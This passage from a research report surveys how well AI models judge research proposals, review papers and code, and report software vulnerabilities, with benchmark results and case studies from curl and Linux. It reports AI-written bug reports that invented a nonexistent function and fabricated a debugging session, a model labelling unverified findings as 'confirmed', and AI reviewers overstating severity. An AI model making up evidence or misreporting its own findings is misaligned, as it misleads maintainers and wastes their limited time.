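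Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and none scored clearly above or below chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best at carrying out long tasks, but they also scored near 50%.

The test is small, so these scores are noisy. A model that guesses will average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 points, so guessing usually produces a score between 40% and 60%. Fable's 60% is at the top of that range, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would also score about 60% on average. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this calculation suggests, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Fable's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which is better evidence that it wasn't guessing. The 17-point gap between Fable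 and the human estimate is about two and a half standard errors, so it is more reliable than any ranking of the models.

The lowest scores may just be bad luck, but a consistent bias can also push a model below 50%, and Baig and colleagues found one in the models they tested. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

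The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of people after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models could not search the web. Opus 4.6 had also helped select the proposals by discarding those it rated poorly, so the remaining differences may have been the kind that models are bad at detecting.

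### Expert preference and actual results

A more basic objection is that experts may be wrong about which research will succeed. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of disagreements in the discussions to different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Only experiments can settle the factual disagreements, and a model that disagreed with the experts might turn out to be right. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, cites an earlier study in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but their advantage disappeared once researchers carried them out.

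Other tests use later outcomes instead of expert opinion, but later outcomes aren't always a better standard. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranked 38 papers by how quickly they gathered citations, which partly measures popularity. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026, and the models fell well short. In that test, a good proposal would count against a model if nobody pursued it.

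Two studies from October 2026 used the results of experiments instead. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight machine-learning problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip for each. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code, so the score depended mainly on judgment. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. The main measure was:

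compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

A model that achieved in 20 hours what the expert achieved in 40 would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts.

Models did worse than experts in TASTE, but at least one did better in TasteVal. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in TASTE, which may account for part of the difference. The tasks also differ. In TASTE, a model has to judge a whole project before it starts, whereas in TasteVal it sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next, so it can quickly abandon a bad idea. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the TasteVal problems for their fast feedback.

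Kanke's experiment combines advance judgments with actual results. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working once alone and once as a team, proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, predicted their outcomes and ranked them. AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and a panel of three AI models judged which experiment in each set of five was most valuable.

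The panel considered 194 of the models' proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, but the models were not clearly able to pick out the best. Their first choices matched the panel's more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than taking the experiment the model had written first. The models' predictions were also not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans.

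This fits the results of TASTE better than those of TasteVal, and it resembles the weak relationship between writing proofs and checking them in *AdvancedMathBench*. The evidence is limited because the study covered only seven papers, and two of the three models on the panel had also proposed experiments.

Running an experiment doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Four of Kanke's model runs tested the same idea. In three, the model decided in advance that a difference of 5 percentage points would count as success, and the experiment succeeded. In the fourth, the model chose 8 points and the experiment failed, although the AI reviewers thought all four results supported the idea.

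### Expert ratings of AI and human reviews

A finished paper gives a reviewer more to check, including data, methods and sometimes code. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers had written some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others from the same early manuscripts.

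The scientists, who were experts in the papers' subfields, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning the problem was really in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was, they rated its significance. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on every rating. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported, which offset the errors in the composite score.

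The conditions probably favoured the models. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms and to quote evidence for each. The human reviewers had written for a journal editor without those instructions. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8. If the composite is the share of criticisms that pass all three tests, an average GPT-5.2 review would contain about 2.5 good ones. A human review with 8.8 criticisms and the top-rated reviewer's score would contain about 4.2 good ones, but also more weak ones.

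One AI reviewer objected that a physics paper's software would fail when two training examples were nearly identical. To support this, it quoted the paper, the submitted code and a software library's documentation, and it reported running a small test that crashed the program. Human reviewers often lack the time for such checks. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

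Kim and colleagues also identified 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms:

- The models didn't know the methods that a particular subfield considers normal.
- They lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files.
- They treated minor issues as serious.

The last of these resembles the excessive penalties that made GPT-5.5 reject valid proofs. A specialist would often recognise when a criticism is based on ignorance of the subfield, but an editor from another field might not.

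Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human reviewers. Criticisms from two different models overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Agreement among three AI reviewers may therefore count for little more than one reviewer's opinion. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that journals can have this problem without knowing it, because human reviewers who privately consult similar models will tend to make the same mistakes.

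### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed papers between August and November 2025. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer.

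The system examined a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, and it could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says the developers had tested the system on specially written papers with mathematical or logical errors.

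Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The system mentioned 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model simply prompted to write a review. The test didn't measure false alarms, so a system could do well by criticising almost everything. The system's final reviews also left out some errors it had found. Its significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

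Authors and committee members then rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses, and the differences in average rating included:

| Quality of the review | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
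| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors but also made more, much like contractors who used OpenAI's code critic. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance badly. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, and misread equations and tables.

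These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and nobody checked the disputed criticisms independently. The AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. Authors may have rated the AI reviews more generously because the AI could not give their paper a low score.

Kim and colleagues found that correct AI criticisms were more often significant. This is compatible with the complaint about importance, because a model can recognise a significant flaw in a paper without being able to judge how important the paper is. Kim and colleagues also limited the models to five criticisms, which prevented the long lists that annoyed people at AAAI.

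### Optional advice and scores that decide

Of the committee members who responded, 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 56% said it had not. In terms of the break-even condition, uptake was low, which limits both the damage from mistaken criticisms and the benefit from correct ones. Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group for testing whether the reviews improved the committee's decisions.

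Even optional advice can do harm if nobody has a chance to correct it. Senior committee members could read the AI reviews when deciding which papers to reject after the first phase, but authors could point out mistakes in those reviews only if their paper passed that phase.

A conference that let an AI score decide would take a much larger risk. An AI that chose between proposals as accurately as Fable did in TASTE would pick the one the expert liked less in four out of ten cases where the expert had a clear preference. People are inconsistent too. Kim and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But human reviewers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while one AI system would apply the same bias to thousands of papers. Authors could learn what raises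 its scores and write accordingly, as some AAAI respondents feared, and organisers would have to retest the system whenever they changed the model.

Organisers can also keep AI criticism out of the decision. Before the 2026 deadline of ICML, another large AI conference, about 4,500 papers received AI feedback that went to their authors but not to reviewers or committee members. A mistaken criticism could then affect a paper only if its authors, who knew the work best, believed it and revised the paper.

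## AI bug reports and patch review in open-source projects

Maintainers of open-source software can't ignore bug reports as freely as authors could ignore ICML's feedback, because a report they dismiss unread might describe a real security hole. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written regularly about the AI-assisted reports the project receives.

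### Reports of flaws that did not exist

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 real ones. But Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that only about 5% of that year's reports had proved valid, a much lower share than in earlier years. About 20% were "AI slop", and others looked like human work but were no better.

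Stenberg analyzed one such report in the slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed a crash to a function that did not exist. The crash never happened, and the debugging session that supposedly recorded it was made up.

Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team looked at each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each, so each report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. With one valid report in twenty, the team handled nineteen others for each real vulnerability. Those would take about 28 hours of the team's time even at the lowest rate, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl. Not all of that time was wasted, since some of the other reports described ordinary bugs, as Stenberg (2025) notes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

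In January 2026, curl received seven bug reports within 16 hours. Some identified real bugs but none a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February and stopped using HackerOne, the platform that had handled curl's reports.

Curl returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards, and the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024. More of the remaining reports described real bugs, too. Better AI tools are a likelier main cause than the end of curl's bounty, because developers from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Ending the bounty may also have helped.

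### Real bugs found with AI

Skilled researchers were finding real bugs in curl with AI while the false reports were at their worst. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of over 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg says the list led to about 50 fixes. The rest included some false alarms and many minor issues that the maintainers disagreed with or didn't think worth fixing. Rogers and Stanislav Fort, of the security company Aisle, soon brought the total to over 400 suspected issues.

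One of the bugs was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade. ZeroPath also found that curl's code for telnet, an old remote-access protocol, broke the protocol's rules. Conventional analysers have to build the program first, so they check only the parts included in that build. ZeroPath could check all the code, including parts for unusual systems that other tools rarely reached.

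Stenberg reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI scanners led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the eight to ten months before May 2026. In October 2025, he had found GitHub's Copilot "mostly underwhelming" as a reviewer of new code, and curl did not use it. By May 2026, curl was using Copilot and another AI reviewer, and he wrote that curl's code would be worse without them.

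### Accurate reports that still took too much time

Two scans with Anthropic's tools show what the newer reports were like. The first used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had given to only a few organisations. The second came from OSS-Scanner, the company's service for checking important open-source projects, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the results:

| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
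|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Bugs but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 4 |

Of OSS-Scanner's findings, 91% were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the spring's 15–16%, because curl had since become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. One of the four mistaken findings was potentially harmful because it had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it reported.

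Mythos had labelled all five of its findings "confirmed". After hours of review, Stenberg's team confirmed only one. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools, though he acknowledged that those tools had already found the easier bugs, which put Mythos at a disadvantage in the comparison. Mythos also separately listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with almost no false alarms. Anthropic later found a high-severity vulnerability in curl, which Stenberg cited in his weekly email of 14 November 2026 as a reason for joining OSS-Scanner.

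By then the main problem was the number of accurate reports. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. In his October slides, Stenberg added that better reports take longer to assess, because the team has to work out whether a real flaw could endanger anyone.

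The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan. OpenAI accepted that its own code reviewer would miss more bugs so that engineers would have fewer false alarms to check.

In response, Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity curl vulnerabilities publicly, so that more people could help assess and fix them. He complained that AI models were finding combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. But curl couldn't dismiss every low-severity report, because another organisation could still list a real flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

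Some people advised him to ignore all AI-written reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He said that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI, and that ignoring them would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed. He still found the reports far too long.

The most recent figures are in Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026. OSS-Scanner had sent 25 more findings, all low-severity, and curl had postponed them until after its next release. The project had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. AI reviewers assisted, but people still approved every code change. In November, Stenberg had said that curl might reconsider its place in the OSS-Scanner programme if the findings remained so trivial.

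### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. An AI system called Sashiko now reviews many of these patches. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March on behalf of a team at Google, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and examines each patch in several stages, looking for different kinds of problem.

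Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs identified by a "Fixes:" tag, a line in a later patch that names the change being corrected. Sashiko found 53% of them. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so this is good evidence that Sashiko can add to human review. But the test left out every bug they had caught before the code was merged, so it isn't evidence that Sashiko could replace human reviewers.

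The false-alarm rate is much less certain. After reading some of the reviews, Gushchin judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial issues. Sashiko's documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of them as debatable. That figure could mean the share of comments that are wrong or the share of sound patches that receive a wrong comment, and the two can differ a lot. Gushchin asked for a collection of patches known to be free of faults, which would allow a proper test.

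Two days after the announcement, a routine set of patches started an argument, which the Linux news site LWN covered in *The role of LLMs in patch review* (2026). Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Stoakes answered that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were correct.

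The share of reviews with at least one correct comment can be much higher than the share of comments that are correct. If each review contains four comments, and each comment independently has a 20% chance of being right, 59% of reviews will contain at least one correct comment. So a hit rate of about 60% is possible even when four out of five comments are wrong. This example is invented, and Sashiko's comments may be much more reliable, but we can't tell from Morton's figure.

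In his reply to Gushchin's announcement (2026), Stoakes said he was going to fix bugs that Sashiko had found in his own patches and that he expected the tool to get much better. He and Morton disagreed about whether authors should have to answer comments that might be wrong.

Developers also disagreed about letting Sashiko endorse patches. In a mailing-list thread called *Stop false review statements*, one developer objected when Sashiko added a "Reviewed-by" tag, which records a reviewer's opinion that a patch is ready. They argued that a program cannot hold an opinion, and that Sashiko produced too many false alarms to be trusted with the tag. Another developer replied that the rules on AI contributions didn't forbid Sashiko from adding it.

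Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was more enthusiastic, and said during a July dispute over Sashiko that AI was "clearly a useful" tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that kernel developers were also using AI from Meta for code review by October.

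### Mistaken comments on tricky code

Readers of the LWN article debated whether false alarms can be useful. One commenter, khim (2026), claimed that code Sashiko wrongly flags is usually tricky enough to deserve an explanatory comment, which would mean that hardly any of its false alarms are worthless.

In curl, for example, an AI analyser reported that a function would crash if the calling code left out one of its arguments. The description above the function wrongly listed that argument as optional. The code was fine, so the maintainers corrected the description, which might otherwise have misled a programmer later. In his weekly email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg likewise said that several recent reports had turned out to be about unclear documentation.

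Another commenter, pm215 (2026), objected that correcting a human reviewer at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false alarms are "pure loss". Too many false alarms also lead developers to ignore the real ones. When others pointed out that a false alarm can show where a code comment is needed, pm215 replied that the developer still has to spend the same time reviewing it.

Whether this is worth the time probably depends on how busy the developer is. A third commenter, calvinowens (2026), learned from rejecting Sashiko's mistakes but understood why someone in a hurry would see them only as a waste of time. Another, pbonzini (2026), found six things worth changing in a recent set of patches and said most developers they had talked to thought the false-alarm rate was acceptable.

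### No comparison without the reviewer

These accounts can show that AI found real bugs, but not whether the software is better than it would otherwise have been. Nobody knows what curl's maintainers would have found or built with the time they spent on AI-assisted reports. They normally fix several hundred bugs per release anyway. Many of the bugs in the newer reports had never affected a user, so the number of fixes may overstate the benefit.

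Another LWN commenter, iabervon (2026), pointed out that Gushchin's test doesn't show how often developers introduce a new bug because of a wrong comment. If Sashiko caught half of the existing bugs but its other comments led developers to add twice as many, the kernel would be worse off. There is no evidence that this is happening, but detecting it would take a different kind of test. Developers could withhold Sashiko's comments from a random half of patches, then compare how many patches in each half later needed a fix and how much time people spent on them.

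### Useful and harmful reports

Curl's useful reports differ most clearly from its false ones in having a reproducer, a small test that triggers the problem. Stenberg says AI now often writes good reproducers, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job. A maintainer has to run the test, since the false report in Stenberg's slides came with made-up output. A reproducer also can't establish whether a flaw is dangerous. OSS-Scanner supplied one with each finding, but most findings weren't vulnerabilities.

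Results also seem to be better when the person using the tool understands the code. Rogers's first list led to about 50 fixes in the same year that people with less knowledge were reporting invented bugs to curl. He also used a specialised analyser, so his skill may not explain all of the difference. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

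Under the bounty, senders also had little to lose by being wrong. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation for invalid reports, but anyone can open a new account. Curl's average reward was about $1,100, so even a report with a 1% chance of being right had an expected reward of about $11. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in tests that don't penalise wrong answers.

Stenberg considered a fee that curl would refund for valid reports, but thought it would seem hostile in a project that tries to be open to everyone. The fee would also have had to equal the reward to make reports unprofitable when they were less than 50% likely to be right. Curl removed the reward instead, although Stenberg expected this to put off some skilled researchers too. Curl's current disclosure policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-written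 explanations.

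## Deciding whether to add, combine or leave out a stronger reviewer

The curl and kernel developers adopted AI reviewers without a way to tell how their software would have fared without them. A team still choosing a reviewer can learn a lot more by first trying it on work with known faults. The team should measure the reviewer, then work out whether the faults it catches outweigh the damage it does. It should do both before deciding whether to add more reviewers, how much power to give their verdicts and whether to rely on their stated confidence.

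### Test the reviewer on labelled cases from the job

The test needs real examples of the work, both sound and faulty, with labels the team trusts. The examples should be about as hard as the actual job. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When verifiers rejected right answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. So a false-alarm rate measured on easy cases will probably underestimate the rate on a job with many hard ones.

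A stronger model is usually the better candidate to test first. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, gave 18 judges pairs of answers that people had already compared. They then changed something irrelevant to quality, for example by making the worse answer longer or telling the judge that most people preferred it. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve such biases and measures how many of a judge's right verdicts they reverse:

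| Judge | Type | Accuracy before the change | Right verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Large, general | 83.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large, general | 83.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small, general | 75.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small, general | 71.8% | 26.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Small, trained to score answers | 83.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Small, trained to score answers | 83.1% | 23.3% |

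The large general models were more accurate than the small ones and harder to mislead. But one small scoring model did about as well as the large models, although only nine of the biases applied to it. The other scoring model was just as accurate as the first on ordinary pairs but twice as easy to mislead, so a test of a reviewer should include misleading cases. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and they differ in training as well as size.

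Upgrading a judge by one size or release often brings no reliable gain. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. They made 18 comparisons between each judge and the next one up, using three sets of paired answers. Only two gains remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and both came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. On the PandaLM set, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%, although the largest has nearly twenty times as many parameters.

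An upgrade may have had an effect even where the gain wasn't significant, since one of the sets had only 419 pairs. No judge was best on every set, so a public ranking is a poor substitute for a test on the job itself. Upgrades seem to reduce some biases. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. The team should rerun the whole test after each upgrade and record detection and false alarms separately, because a judge can become stricter without any change in its overall accuracy.

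### Compute the net effect

Labelled cases directly supply the two products in the break-even condition, h·r and f·d. The first is the share of wrong answers that end up right after review (g), and the second is the share of right answers that end up wrong (s). Review then raises accuracy only if the base rate of error, p, is high enough:

p > s / (g + s)

Tanveer's olympiad experiment supplies the counts for an example. Gemini's review of its own answers repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers, so g is 0.19. It also rejected 18 of 52 right answers. If every false rejection had spoiled an answer, s would be 0.35. The gpt-oss-20b reviewer repaired 12 wrong answers and rejected one right answer. The thresholds are:

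| Reviewer | Right answers spoiled | Review pays if the share of wrong answers is above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself, as measured | 3 of 52 | 24% |
| Gemini itself, if every false rejection spoiled an answer | 18 of 52 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b, as measured | 0 of 52 | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, if its false rejection spoiled an answer | 1 of 52 | 7% |

Gemini got 48% of the problems wrong, which is between its two thresholds. A team should compute both, because the measured threshold applies only while the author model ignores bad criticism as often as it did in the test, and a new author model may accept bad criticism more often.

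The false rejection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 right answers, one of which was rejected. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, which would raise gpt-oss-20b's threshold from 7% to about 29%. A team that sees no false rejections in 300 sound cases can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

All these thresholds assume that the measured rates stay the same when the base rate of error changes. They may not, because a better author makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot. In mathematics, Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake consistently to the end.

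If gpt-oss-20b's repairs fell in the same proportion, from 12 to 3, its threshold would rise from 7% to 24%. But verifiers in the study were slightly more likely to accept right answers from strong models, which would lower the threshold. The team has to measure both rates again when the author changes.

### What happens to rejected work

The break-even calculation assumes that someone revises each rejected answer. A team can instead discard it and ask for a new one until the reviewer accepts. For this arrangement, the team can use Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, which is how much more often accepted answers are right than answers overall. If the author could try as often as necessary, the final answers would ideally be right as often as the accepted ones. Tanveer's counts give a surprising result:

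| Reviewer | Answers accepted | Right answers among them | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 34 (83%) | 31 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72 | 51 (71%) | 19 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 52 (53%) | 1 point |

By this measure, Gemini is a better reviewer of its own work than gpt-oss-20b, although its criticism led to fewer repairs. Here, a false rejection leads to another attempt, which may also be right. Verifier gain is positive whenever the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, no matter how few answers are wrong. A harsh reviewer may therefore help when it only decides which answers to reject and retry, but do harm when its criticism is used to revise them.

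Tanveer didn't test repeated attempts, and the table probably overstates what they would achieve. On a problem that Gemini almost always gets wrong, trying again mostly produces more wrong answers, and one of them may eventually pass review. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of open models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The measure predicted the actual improvement better as the number of attempts grew.

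They also found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families. Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking an obscure fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it.

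### When some mistakes cost more than others

Both calculations count every error equally, but losing a rare valid proof may be much worse than asking an expert to read an invalid one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate first and then catch as many invalid solutions as possible. For each valid solution that reaches an expert, the expert has to read this many solutions in total:

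1 + p(1−h) / ((1−p)(1−f))

The OSVerify system separates finding errors from confirming them. One model examines the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and proposes anything that might be wrong. A validator then judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. DeepSeek's meta-verification used a similar second check in training. On research-level mathematics, gpt-oss-120b judged specific proposed errors considerably more reliably than whole solutions.

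At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid solutions to these research problems, compared with 35.9% when the same model was asked for repeated verdicts on the whole solution. If only one solution in twenty were valid, an expert would read about 9 solutions per valid one with OSVerify, instead of 14 with repeated verdicts. Averaged over three benchmarks, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b cut expert reviews of invalid solutions by 46% compared with repeated verdicts. With a specially trained validator, it cut them by 57%. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers gave it.

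The cutoff for rejecting a solution still has to come from labelled cases. A very strict limit on false alarms can also prevent the reviewer from rejecting any solutions. This happened with the version using gpt-oss-120b without special training when Nie and colleagues allowed no false alarms on a set of undergraduate competition problems.

### Check whether the reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding reviewers helps only if they err on different items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of these errors, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average error is

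v × (1 + (k−1)ρ) / k

because each judge's errors vary together with those of the other k−1 judges. With n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

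The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of items, though some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed on. A team needs labelled cases to identify the best judge.

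Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on the LLMBar benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably produce reviewers that make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided only 1.41 effective votes. Lu and colleagues found larger gains between model families than within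 them, but they studied smaller open models.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel's errors more independent. Frontier models' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A panel of six frontier and five open models had 3.83 effective votes, the most of any panel that Hossain and colleagues compared on these answers. But the three-model panel's majority vote was right more often, 93.3% of the time compared with 91.5%, because its members were much more accurate. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate.

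Effective votes can therefore show that a panel is redundant, but not which panel to use. The average can also hide a small group of judges that fail together on certain items. The practical test is to compare the panel with its best single member on new labelled cases, counting items rather than votes. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' verdicts on 100 items as 1,000 independent observations, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

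### Limit what a verdict can change

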